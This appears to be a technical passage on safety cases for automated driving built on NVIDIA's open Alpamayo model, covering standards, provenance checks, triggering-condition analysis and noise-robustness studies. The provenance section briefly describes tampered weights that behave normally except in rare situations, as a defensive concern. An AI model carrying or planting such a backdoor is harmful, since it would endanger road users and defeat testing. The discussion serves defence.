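Another difficulty with component qualification is that nobody can write a complete specification for driving. Engineers can specify simpler tasks, such as detecting stop signs. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) requires a detector to locate stop signs correctly in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that the standard assumes engineers can specify a component fully, while learned components are trained on incomplete sets of examples. It recommends separate requirements for functions that engineers cannot specify. It also recommends allowing machine learning only inside individual components, because most system safety techniques cannot be used on an end-to-end system. Alpamayo is close to an end-to-end system.

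Automakers cannot yet make a proven-in-use argument. Alpamayo's download count doesn't support one, because it doesn't measure hours on the road. Even a long driving record for one automaker's version would support another's safety case only if both used nearly the same network in similar conditions.

Open-source software already poses similar problems. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the standard allows open-source modules if their developers followed the necessary safety standards, but that engineers of automated vehicles relied heavily on modules whose developers had not. Engineers can at least read the source code of a conventional open-source library and trace it to a requirement.

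### What the standards for AI and autonomy add

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives little direct help with a third-party model. It devotes a chapter to confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, but its stated scope includes no specific guidance for tools that themselves use AI. The scope also excludes the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle, although engineers may use the document as a reference where nothing better exists. The document therefore offers only general advice on a model that labels training data in a data centre, while fully covering the network that learns from those labels and goes into the car.

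According to ISO's table of contents, the document's 2024 draft had an annex with headings on transfer learning (starting from a network trained for another task), distillation and changes to a model. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO (2024) lists the specification as due for revision, so later editions may be more definite.

Hawkins's report, written for the British standards body BSI, shows how engineers might handle a pre-trained model. In its example, an imaginary team has to detect road signs in Britain. The team starts with weights from an autonomous truck, because training from scratch would cost more, and continues training on about 52,000 images from German roads. It checks these images against five data requirements. For example, it removes signs that don't exist in Britain and adds synthetic images of heavy rain, because too few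 of the real ones show it.

The images must also cover every viable combination of six conditions, including fog, glare and damage to the sign. With three or four levels for each condition, there are up to 1,728 combinations. The team can count how many of these its own images cover, but it does not check the truck's training data this way. It justifies the truck's weights by arguing that the driving scenes are similar enough. It then relies on tests that use a separate verification set made by people who did not work on the model.

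This is reasonable for a sign detector, where the team can test the result against a short list of requirements. An automaker could follow the same pattern with Alpamayo, but its argument for similarity would be much weaker. Hawkins's team knows which truck the weights came from and how they were used there. The automaker would have to argue that driving in its city resembles 115,000 hours of driving that it can't see.

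UL 4600, which covers the safety case as a whole, has a chapter on tool qualification, off-the-shelf components and legacy components. UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the standard as technology neutral, so an automaker may use a pre-trained model if it can argue that the vehicle is safe. According to GlobalSpec's scope summary, the safety case can also draw on work done under ISO 26262 and SOTIF. There may be little such work for a downloaded model, in which case the automaker would have to produce the evidence itself.

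### What a contract provides and a model card does not

When two companies develop a safety-related part together, ISO 26262 requires them to sign a development interface agreement. The agreement sets out who does which safety work, what documents they exchange and whom to contact about problems. An open model comes with a model card, a page where the developer describes the model, its data and its tests.

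| | Development interface agreement | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | The companies divide it between them in writing | NVIDIA advises the integrator to do more testing |
| Evidence | The supplier hands over agreed analyses and test reports | NVIDIA publishes a card, code and benchmark scores |
| Hardware | The companies agree on the hardware for the car | NVIDIA tested one type of data-centre processor |
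| Faults found later | The supplier has to report safety problems | The automaker has to watch public channels |
| Audits | The customer can assess the supplier's safety work | The automaker has no right to one |

NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 2 Super is fairly detailed by the standards of open models. It gives the size of the driving dataset, about 13 years of continuous recording, and names the sensors and the base model, Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner. But it doesn't break this data down by country, season, road type or time of day, so an automaker in Madrid can't tell how many hours of driving on Spanish roundabouts, if any, the model learned from. The description of the evaluation data mentions bad weather, pedestrians and complex intersections but doesn't give the amount of each.

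NVIDIA tested the model on an H100, a data-centre processor, and the model card states that other processor designs "have not yet been validated". Under ISO/PAS 8800, the automaker has to identify the differences between the development hardware and the car's computer and assess their effect on safety. The card also lists minimum software versions, but a safety case needs exact versions because a later release of a library can change the arithmetic slightly and produce a different path.

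NVIDIA's figures also come from several camera arrangements. The public example programs it validated use six cameras. The memory measurement used seven, and NVIDIA had not separately measured memory use with six. NVIDIA provides a four-camera configuration for closed-loop simulation. In the six-camera arrangement, the model uses a rear telephoto camera to answer questions but a front one to plan paths. An automaker that quoted the closed-loop score, the memory figure and the example programs together would be describing three different set-ups.

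The model card recommends further testing with the integrator's own data, following the V-model, in which engineers break requirements down level by level, build the parts, and then test each level against its requirements. The advice is sound, but it leaves the automaker to do the safety work that a supplier would normally share.

Support is similarly informal. NVIDIA directs questions to a forum, bug reports to the code-hosting site GitHub and security problems to a separate disclosure programme. In 2026, NVIDIA announced that the discussion tab on Alpamayo 1.5's download page would close on 31 August and asked users to continue open threads elsewhere. An automaker that had cited one of those threads in its safety case would have needed to keep its own copy.

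The difficulty arises when an automaker treats NVIDIA's model card as if it were a supplier's safety documentation. This doesn't mean that the card itself is bad.

### What the EU AI Act lets an automaker demand

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has generally required developers of new general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limits, the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected that data. An automaker could use this information to support its first premise.

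It is doubtful whether Alpamayo counts as a general-purpose model. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. They exclude models that meet both conditions but can only do a narrow set of tasks. Alpamayo 2 Super writes text, though mostly about driving. Its base model, Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, is more likely to qualify, but its documentation would not necessarily cover the driving data.

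Even for a general-purpose model, the Act removes this duty if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

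The Commission's guidelines do not accept a licence as open source if it forbids commercial use. NVIDIA's original terms for Alpamayo 1 would have failed that test. OpenMDW-1.1 probably passes it. If so, the licence change that allowed automakers to use Alpamayo in cars also weakened any claim they had to its documentation.

The public summary would not replace that documentation, because the Commission's template lets developers report the amount of data in very wide ranges. The Alpamayo 2 Super card uses similar ranges, listing "10,000 to 1 Million Hours" of video before giving the more useful figure of 115,000 hours.

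The AI Act normally requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. A separate exemption for vehicles removes this requirement, and nearly all the other high-risk rules, for systems in cars that need type approval, meaning an authority's approval before sale. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules. The exemption doesn't cancel the duties of general-purpose model developers, so an automaker could still request documentation from the developer of a closed model. For Alpamayo, an automaker has no clear right under the Act to much more than NVIDIA already publishes.

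### What open weights make possible

The automaker can download the model itself, which many suppliers would never hand over, and keep the same version throughout a car's life. NVIDIA also offers Alpamayo 1.5 as a hosted service, but the operator of a hosted service can change or withdraw it.

A fixed file also lets an automaker reproduce the model's decisions. Alpamayo generates its reasoning and path partly at random, but NVIDIA's example code fixes the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. With the same seed, inputs, software and hardware, the model should produce the same output. An automaker that logged these in its cars could replay the last seconds before a crash, changing one thing at a time to see whether the path changes. With a supplier's closed software, it might have to ask the supplier to do this.

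Engineers can also record the network's internal signals, or calculate which small changes to an image would affect the path most, and use the results to find weaknesses. NVIDIA promotes Alpamayo as a model whose decisions developers can "inspect, validate and trust", but engineers can see all 34 billion parameters without knowing what most of them contribute to a decision such as a left turn.

Knowing how a developer trained a model makes it easier to decide what to test. KE:SAI describes a common fault in models that learn by imitating human drivers. In most recordings, a car's current speed is a good guide to its speed a moment later, so a network can learn to keep its speed instead of responding to the road, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI therefore adds the speed input only after its network has learned to recognise what is in the scene. It also hides the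 three points that mark the route ahead, each 91% of the time, so that the network can't simply steer from one to the next. About 75% of training samples therefore contain none of the points (0.91³ ≈ 0.75).

Anyone who downloads KE:SAI's model can read about these precautions. Alpamayo also receives the car's recent motion, but an automaker without its training recipe has to test for the fault. It could replay the same video while varying the speed given to the model, and check whether the model still brakes for a stopped lorry. Such a test can partly make up for not knowing how the model was trained, but only for faults that engineers already suspect.

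The automaker can also fix a fault without waiting for the developer, by training the model further on new examples. KE:SAI argues that closed training recipes and high computing costs slow this work even when the weights are open. If an automaker doesn't know why a model fails on wet cobbles, it may add thousands of clips of wet cobbles before finding that reflected headlights were the cause.

Outsiders can test the model without NVIDIA having to run anything, as KE:SAI did. An automaker can cite such results as independent evidence about the original models, though it can't tell whether the test scenes resemble Alpamayo's private training data.

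The automaker can claim to know exactly which file it has, what its own training data contains and how the final network behaves in its tests, but it can't honestly claim to know where Alpamayo's behaviour came from. It would therefore list Alpamayo's unknown training data as a residual risk and rely more heavily on the search for failures, test coverage and independent checks.

### What survives a change to the model

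A test result applies only to the network and set-up that were tested. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 requires a manufacturer to re-approve any modified AI system before it goes back into use. But the automaker doesn't have to redo the whole safety case, because some of the evidence concerns the road, the car or the feature rather than the network.

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights while keeping its structure. The new training can overwrite earlier skills, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A model tuned on one city's summer recordings might get better at that city's junctions and worse in heavy rain. It may also lose some of its ability to reason about causes. The automaker should test the original and the tuned model on the same scenes, including conditions that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

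Less of the evidence about the original model applies after distillation. The student learns to match the teacher on clips that the automaker chose, and the two may behave differently on other inputs. The student may inherit the teacher's faults even where it doesn't reproduce the teacher's good results. An audit of the teacher's labels is still useful evidence about the student's training data.

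Compression looks like a smaller change, because it leaves the network's structure alone and aims to preserve its behaviour. In quantization, a common method, engineers store each weight *w* with fewer bits by rounding it to a multiple of a step size *s*:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3. Each error is small, but in a network with two billion weights the errors can add up and affect some scenes more than others.

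Embedl's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B-W4A16-Edge2* (2026) is a compressed version of a small NVIDIA model from the same family as Alpamayo 1.5's language model. Embedl stored most weights in four bits, which would reduce two billion weights from about 4 GB to 1 GB, but kept sensitive layers at 16 bits because rounding does more damage there. Embedl publishes measurements of accuracy and speed, but an average accuracy figure can't show whether the model got worse at seeing pedestrians at night. An extra company can also complicate the supply chain. Embedl's licence forbids redistribution of the compressed parts, so an automaker would need another agreement before selling cars that contain them.

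A new release from the developer can change the whole model while barely changing its scores. On 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, NVIDIA reports an average path error of 0.911 m for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.916 m for a model it lists as Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, counting the best of six sampled paths. In closed-loop simulation, they scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.37 ± 0.10, respectively. The newer model probably drives somewhat better on average, though the ranges overlap. An automaker still has to know where each model fails, because two models with almost the same average can fail in different situations.

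### A worked example of change-impact analysis

Before a company changes a safety-related system, ISO 26262 requires it to analyse what the change will affect. Suppose the example automaker had started in spring 2026 with Alpamayo 1.5 as its teacher and finished a safety case for the Level 2 version of its city feature. In August it decides to retrain the student with Alpamayo 2 Super as the new teacher. The student's structure, the cameras, the in-car computer and the ODD stay the same.

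The engineers first list how the teacher has changed. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) lists Cosmos-Reason2 as its language model, whereas Alpamayo 2 Super uses Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner. The new teacher has more than three times as many parameters, accepts up to seven cameras, and can mark objects in the image when it writes labels. Almost every label will therefore differ at least slightly, and so will every weight in the student. The engineers then decide what to do with each piece of evidence in the safety case.

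| Evidence | Effect of the new teacher | Action |
|---|---|---|
| ODD and hazard analysis | The feature still does the same job on the same streets | Keep, after a short review |
| Test scenarios | Engineers picked some of them because the old student failed there | Keep, and search for new failures |
| Audit of labels | The old audit covers labels from a different model | Repeat for each important condition |
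| Delay on the in-car computer | The structure is the same, but longer reasoning traces could slow the model | Measure again |
| Simulation and track results | They describe the old student | Repeat |
| Tests of the radar check alone | The radar and its software are unchanged | Keep |
| Tests of the radar check with the model | The new student may make errors that the radar misses | Repeat |

The test scenarios are easy to get wrong. If the automaker built them around the old student model's failures, the new one may do well only because its weaknesses are different. A fair comparison needs scenarios that the engineers chose without looking at either model's results.

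The automaker also needs to compare the old and new students scene by scene. Suppose the old one fails 100 of 10,000 simulated scenes and the new one fails 80. The new student may have fixed 50 of the old failures and introduced 30 new ones. If most of the fixed failures were awkward stops and ten of the new ones were collisions with pedestrians, the car has become more dangerous even though it fails fewer scenes. The automaker should examine all 30 new failures before release, and either correct them or explain in the safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable.

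This analysis also helps the automaker decide whether to adopt a new release. Keeping the old teacher requires no new testing, and the licence doesn't require an upgrade. But if NVIDIA announces that the newer model fixes a serious fault, the automaker has to find out whether its own student learned that fault from the old teacher.

### Checking where the weights came from

All of this assumes that the automaker has the file the developer released. The definition of provenance in ISO's draft on pre-existing software covers the origins, custody and ownership of software and its data. For a downloaded model, that means recording who published the file, where the automaker got it and who has handled it since.

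Third-party copies make a model's origin harder to verify, because a familiar model card isn't evidence that the weights published with it are genuine. One third-party copy of Alpamayo 1 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face carries NVIDIA's own card, which says the release took place "via this repository". That was true on NVIDIA's page, but on the copy it refers to the wrong repository. The copied card also lists the old non-commercial licence. There is no reason to think that anyone altered this copy.

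An automaker can reduce the risk by downloading the model from the developer's own account and computing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the developer has published a hash or digital signature through a separate channel, the automaker can check the file against it. It should repeat the check whenever the file moves, for example from the data centre to the factory. It should take the same precautions with the code that loads the model and with any compressed version from another company.

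Someone who tampered with a model's weights could make it behave normally except in rare situations, so ordinary driving tests might not reveal the tampering. Fine-tuning might not remove it. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer published. If bad data had affected the model during training, the hash would still match, and the automaker would have to rely on its own tests and on checks outside the model to prevent harm.

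## Finding the conditions that make the model fail

An automaker that can't see a model's training data has to search for the model's weaknesses. The second premise of the example safety case is that the engineers have searched well enough to know which conditions make the model drive dangerously, and that for each one they have fixed the model, kept the car away from the condition or accepted the risk. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, describes how to organise this search. An automaker can follow most of the standard with a downloaded model, but some of the recommended methods assume that engineers understand how the planner works.

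### Weaknesses and triggers

A SOTIF failure needs both a weakness in the system and a situation that exposes it. ISO (2022) calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the situation a triggering condition. The insufficiency may be a performance limit, such as a radar with too short a range, or a gap in the specification, such as an unusual road sign missing from the requirements. In ISO's example, a car on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The functional insufficiency is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle.

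Suppose the example automaker's car drives west at sunset and doesn't slow down for a cyclist ahead. The low sun is the triggering condition, and the model's inability to pick out a cyclist against glare is the functional insufficiency. Failing to slow down is the hazardous behaviour. The hazard, meaning the resulting source of possible harm, is a car closing on a cyclist. It exists even if the cyclist swerves away in time. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) defines a trigger as a combination of conditions. The model might cope with low sun on a dry road but not with glare reflected off a wet one.

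A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. Engineers who list everything that could go wrong usually find both faults and triggering conditions, and have to sort them. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) began with 103 ways in which a system's control loops could lead to a loss. Only 55 could involve a triggering condition. Most of the rest were failures of control units or communication networks.

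Drivers can also cause problems through misuse, which ISO divides into direct and indirect. Switching on the city feature on a country road is direct misuse, and it can be a triggering condition because it may lead the model to make a mistake. Falling asleep while using the Level 2 version is indirect misuse, because it doesn't make the model fail but removes the person who would have corrected the failure. Sleeping is not misuse at Level 4.

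### The ISO 21448 analysis

For the example automaker, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the feature, its ODD and its known limits.
2. Identify the hazards, rate the risks and decide how much risk is acceptable. One hazard is that the car doesn't brake for a cyclist.
3. List the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to each hazard, and judge whether the car's response to each trigger is acceptable.
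4. Where it isn't, change the system, restrict the feature, hand control to the driver or act against misuse. The automaker could fit a camera that copes better with glare, or keep the car off west-facing roads at sunset. At Level 4 it can't hand control to the driver.
5. Plan the tests, run the known hazardous scenarios, and then search for unknown ones.
6. Decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.
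7. Watch for new problems once the cars are on the road.

Any change in step 4 alters the description in step 1, so the engineers repeat the process from there. The standard calls a suspected trigger a "potential" triggering condition until they have shown that it causes hazardous behaviour.

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, worked through step 3 for a conventional motorway planner, an optimisation program that repeatedly calculates the best path for the next six seconds. They examined its ODD, architecture, algorithm and extreme operating values, and listed more than a dozen potential insufficiencies and over twenty triggers. One gap in the specification was that the planner had no rule for clearing a lane for ambulances in a traffic jam, which German drivers must do.

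Another weakness followed from the planner's design. A car that brakes steadily at *a* metres per second squared takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop from speed *v*. It can stop within the planner's horizon *T* only if

v ≤ aT

With *T* = 6 s and braking of 8 m/s², the limit is 48 m/s, about 173 km/h. On a wet road that allows 4 m/s², it is about 86 km/h. Above the limit, a stationary queue just beyond the horizon is a potential trigger. The same calculation works for Alpamayo, whose 6.4-second horizon is public. At 50 km/h, the example car needs only 2.2 m/s² to stop in time, so this trigger shouldn't arise in its ODD, except perhaps on ice.

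Most other parts of the analysis are harder to apply to Alpamayo. Conrad and Schildbach could work out from their planner's equations where its tyre model would become inaccurate. Their planner also returns an error code when it can't find a collision-free path, which can warn the rest of the car that something has triggered a weakness. Alpamayo, by contrast, produces a path for every scene, including those it interprets incorrectly.

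A supplier can do much of this work for the automaker. ISO 21448 has its own version of the safety element out of context, for which the supplier documents its assumptions of use and the triggers and insufficiencies it has found. An automaker that downloads a model's weights has to compile that list itself.

### Where the list of triggers comes from

There is no mature method for finding triggering conditions systematically, according to Wan's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), which an engineer at Mercedes-Benz co-supervised. *Risk Management Core* (2023) finds no method in ISO 21448 for gaps in the specification. A second edition of the standard reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

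Most teams can start from what experts already know. Conrad and Schildbach knew of no database of common triggers for planners, so they borrowed some from a study of lane-keeping systems, including dirty lane markings, direct sunlight, fog, and kerbs that look like lane markings. Such lists take little effort to compile and cover the obvious dangers, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. If ten quantities such as wind speed and road grip can each take a minimum or a maximum, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Conrad and Schildbach proposed simulating only pairs of extreme values, which would leave 180 cases in this example but miss any failure that needs three extremes at once.

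An ontology makes such combinations more systematic. It is a structured vocabulary of the things in a driving scene, their properties and the relations between them. Software can use it to generate candidate triggers. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) separated objects that a car must respond to, such as a pedestrian, from things that only disturb its sensors, such as raindrops. They applied the method to a self-driving street sweeper and found 87 potential triggers. Of the 20 they tested in the field, eight made the vehicle behave dangerously. That is a good result for a method carried out on paper, but the other 67 triggers were not tested, and an ontology can only combine items that somebody has put in it.

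Xing and colleagues decided which combinations mattered by tracing how an error would pass through the perception system. A sensor receives a signal and turns it into data. The recognition software extracts features from the data, such as edges and colours, and uses them to identify an object. Dense fog spoils the signal at the first step. In the 2016 crash of a Tesla into a white lorry trailer, the camera received a usable image, but the software couldn't separate the trailer from the bright sky behind it. Knowing which step failed helps engineers choose a remedy, since a better lens would help in fog but might not have helped with the trailer. Xing and colleagues concede that theoretical analysis of the recognition software is impractical.

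Driving data can reveal triggers that nobody thought of. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, asked experts to draw a network of probable causes and effects for a lidar sensor, then estimated the probabilities from real recordings. Statistical tests picked out scenes that the network explained badly. The experts examined these scenes, proposed triggers that might explain them, added those to the network and tested it again. This method can miss rare triggers because they may not appear in the recordings.

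Language models can help sift the data. In *DriveSOTIF*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several on 1,114 images of difficult scenes to describe the perception risks in a picture and recommend a response. Other language models wrote the captions and answers for these images, and people then reviewed them in one round. A tool like this could search a fleet's recordings for scenes that look risky, but the scenes that look difficult to a language model may not be the ones that make the automaker's own model fail.

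The example automaker can use expert lists and ontologies unchanged, because they mostly describe the world rather than the model. It can trace errors through the camera but not through the network, so mining recorded drives becomes more important. The automaker can run the model on its recordings, compare each plan with what the human driver did, and examine the scenes where they differ most.

### Why a reasoning model is harder to analyse

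Engineers traditionally build automated vehicles and robots from separate modules for perception, planning and control. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with unified models that cover all three. In a modular car, the perception software passes on a list of objects. If the list omits a cyclist, the error is in perception, and if the list includes the cyclist but the car doesn't slow down, the error is in planning. Alpamayo has no such list, so an engineer who sees a bad path can't tell whether the model overlooked the cyclist, misjudged the distance or expected the cyclist to turn off.

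The reasoning trace can describe the scene wrongly. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) reports on 300 runs of Alpamayo 1 (under its original name, Alpamayo R1) in 100 scenes. The traces matched the scene in only 42.5% of cases and omitted 94 pedestrians. An omission isn't always an error, because Alpamayo was trained to name only the causes of its decision, and a pedestrian walking along the pavement may not be one. The model may also have accounted for a pedestrian when planning its path without mentioning them in the trace. A trace that describes an occupied lane as clear is more clearly an error.

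Models can also fail by relying on language habits instead of the image. Most driving consists of carrying straight on, so a model can often be right by guessing. The supplement to *Are VLMs Ready* (2025) notes that "Going ahead" is a common correct answer in its test questions for this reason. The study found that the 12 vision-language models it tested fell back on such verbal expectations when the images got worse. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* describes a similar weakness, in which small changes to the input produce different answers and sometimes near-random guesses. This is a problem for a safety case because a model can give correct answers on many clear roads without having checked that they were clear.

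A model that accepts text can also misinterpret instructions. A passenger who says "stop after the lights" may want the car to cross the junction first, but a model that processes only "stop" and "lights" could halt in the middle of it. The wording is then part of the triggering condition. Perception tests can't reveal this failure because it can happen even when the model detects everything correctly.

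### Eight disturbances and one model

Experiments can find what triggers failures without an explanation of what happens inside the network. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), two NVIDIA employees, tested Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 real driving clips from NVIDIA's public dataset. They ran the model once on each clean clip and once under each of eight artificial disturbances, which gave 15,968 pairs of clean and disturbed results. They fixed the random seed so that any change in the output came from the image and not from chance.

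Four disturbances added random noise to every pixel. The others darkened or brightened the image, or simulated fog with visibility of about 500 or 100 metres. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and pixel values normally run from 0 to 255.

| Disturbance | Rise in average path error | Explanations that changed | Paths that moved by *D* > 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
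| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Darker (0.4 times the brightness) | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brighter (1.6 times) | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dense fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

Path error is the average distance from the path that the human driver took, and on clean images it was 2.00 m. The last column compares the model's clean path *p* with its disturbed path *q*, using a single distance for all 64 points:

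D = √(Σₜ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖²)

*D* is larger than the distance a typical point moves. If each of the 64 points moves by *d* metres, *D* is √64 × *d*, or 8*d*, so a *D* of 5 m means that a typical point moved by about 0.6 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 m as enough for a "multi-lane departure" at motorway speed, but a typical shift of 0.6 m is much less than the width of one lane.

The main result was that the path moved much more when the explanation changed. *D* averaged 21.8 m in the 5,443 pairs with a changed explanation and 4.1 m in the other 10,525, a ratio of 5.3. At a typical point on the path, the shift was about 2.7 m compared with 0.5 m. In one clip, the clean trace was "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead". After the disturbance, the model wrote that no other road user needed attention, and it no longer slowed enough to follow safely.

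A changed explanation is therefore a useful but imperfect warning sign in testing. The correlation between a change of text and *D* was 0.53, so the change accounts for roughly 28% of the variation (0.53²). With the mildest noise, it flagged 79% of the paths that moved by more than 5 m, with false alarms on 4% of the rest. With the heaviest, it flagged 63%, with false alarms on 27%. Even when the explanation stayed the same under heavy noise, *D* averaged 8.6 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that the language part of the model was then relying on familiar phrases while the path deteriorated. The traces didn't reveal this, because they described the lane as clear in equally firm terms whether the image was ruined or clean. A car on the road also couldn't make this comparison, because it has no clean copy of the image.

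Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried six standard filters to clean up the image before it reached the model, and none made a statistically significant difference. The filters reduced *D* by 9.8 m where it had been above 30 m, but increased it by 7.9 m where it had been below 10 m. Some of that pattern is probably regression to the mean, since extreme results tend to become less extreme on a second run whatever the filter does.

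### Noise limits for each kind of scene

*When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a second paper on the same data, measures how much noise the model can tolerate in different types of scene. The limit for each type is the highest tested noise level at which the average path error is no more than 15% above its value on clean images.

| Scene type | Clips | Clean path error | Noise limit (95% range) | Changed-explanation pairs in the two worst bands |
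|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 (30–70) | 13.6% of 22 |
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% of 450 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 (30–70) | 3.0% of 1,501 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 (30–70) | 3.3% of 512 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 (50–70) | 6.8% of 88 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% of 602 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% of 981 |

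The limit for all scenes together was 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit is too strict for four of the six scene types with at least 30 clips. Their explanation is that traffic lights and stop signs stand out even in a noisy image, while keeping to a lane takes more precise vision.

The budget probably accounts for part of the difference. Because it is a percentage, it allows a larger rise in error in scenes where the model was already less accurate. Error may rise by 0.37 m in stop-signal scenes under the budget, but by only 0.20 m in lane keeping. In *Lost in Fog*, error rose most steeply for stop signals and vehicle following, by up to 0.36 m and 0.34 m. The rise for stop signals is just within its budget, but the rise for vehicle following exceeds its budget of 0.26 m.

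The margins are also thin. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeatedly resampled their clips, stop-signal scenes met the limit of 70 in only 56.2% of the samples. Across all the classified clips, the model failed at 70 because its average error was 2.214 m and the budget was 2.209 m. That 5 mm excess moved the overall limit from 70 to 50 because they tested nothing in between. The result for nudging right, such as moving over slightly for a parked van, rests on seven clips, so an engineer can conclude little from it except that more clips are needed.

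### Six severity bands

The last column of the scene table depends on how far the path moved once the explanation had changed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes a set of numbers as a sum of bell curves, to the 5,443 values of *D*. More curves always fit better, so they chose the number of curves with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

*n* is the number of values, *L* measures how well the curves fit, and *m* is the number of quantities to estimate, which is 17 for six curves. A lower score is better, and six curves scored lowest in all 20 attempts.

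| Band | Average *D* | Typical shift per point (*D*/8) | Share of changed-explanation pairs | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 m | 0.7 m | 35% | Near-stop, minor wobble |
| C1 | 16.0 m | 2.0 m | 31% | Creep, noticeable drift |
| C2 | 29.4 m | 3.7 m | 17% | Follow-adjustment |
| C3 | 47.2 m | 5.9 m | 11% | Moderate manoeuvre |
| C4 | 76.0 m | 9.5 m | 4% | Hard manoeuvre |
| C5 | 124.2 m | 15.5 m | 1% | Emergency |

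Priyadershi and Frtunikj use the bands to separate disturbances with similar averages. In cases where the explanation changed, heavy noise and extra brightness moved the path by similar amounts on average (a *D* of 23.3 m and 21.0 m), but heavy noise put 7.5% of those cases in C4 and C5, compared with 4.9% for brightness. The amount of rewording did not indicate severity, since it had almost no correlation with *D*.

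The six curves may not represent six kinds of failure, because a single distribution with a long tail also needs several bell curves to fit it, each wider and farther out than the last. From C3 upwards, each band's average is about 1.6 times the one before, a pattern that a single long tail could also produce. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat the bands as a summary of this dataset and make no claim about how the model decides. An automaker could report only how often *D* exceeds 60 m and lose very little information.

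A high noise limit doesn't imply mild failures. Stop-signal scenes tolerated more noise than lane keeping, but when the explanation changed, the path fell in the two worst bands, C4 and C5, in 11.8% of cases, against 2.9% for lane keeping. Across all pairs, including those in which the explanation stayed the same, about 71 of 2,416 stop-signal pairs (2.9%) had both a changed explanation and a path in those bands. This is almost four times the rate for lane keeping, which was 13 of 1,704 (0.8%). The rate for intersections was slightly higher than for stop signals, at 3.1%, because their explanations changed more often.

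Priyadershi and Frtunikj explain that a switch between stopping and going moves the path a long way, while errors in lane keeping tend to be small drifts. But a larger deviation isn't always more dangerous. Suppose a car at 50 km/h should carry on but instead brakes gently to a halt over 6.4 seconds. *D* would be about 160 m, which is above the average for the worst band. If the car instead drove a full lane to the left, 3.5 m from the correct path at every point, *D* would be 28 m and the error would fall in C2. The unnecessary stop might annoy the driver behind, whereas the drift could put the car in front of a lorry.

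### From a table row to a safety-case entry

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose that a scene type should pass only if the noise is within its limit and the share of changed-explanation cases in the two worst bands is below a maximum, which the automaker sets. For stop signals, the example automaker could begin with an entry like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Camera noise doesn't make the car pass a red light or stop sign more often than the acceptance criterion allows |
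| Triggering condition | Noisy images, for instance when the camera amplifies a weak signal at night |
| Functional insufficiency | The model may switch from stopping to going when noise hides or distorts the signal |
| Provisional noise limit | σ ≤ 50, the lower end of the 95% range |
| Evidence on severity | Alpamayo R1: 11.8% of 602 changed-explanation pairs in C4 or C5 |
| Acceptance criterion | A maximum rate of red-light and stop-sign violations, which the automaker has to justify |
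| Still to do | Repeat the test on the distilled model, measure noise in the production cameras, and count violations in closed-loop tests |

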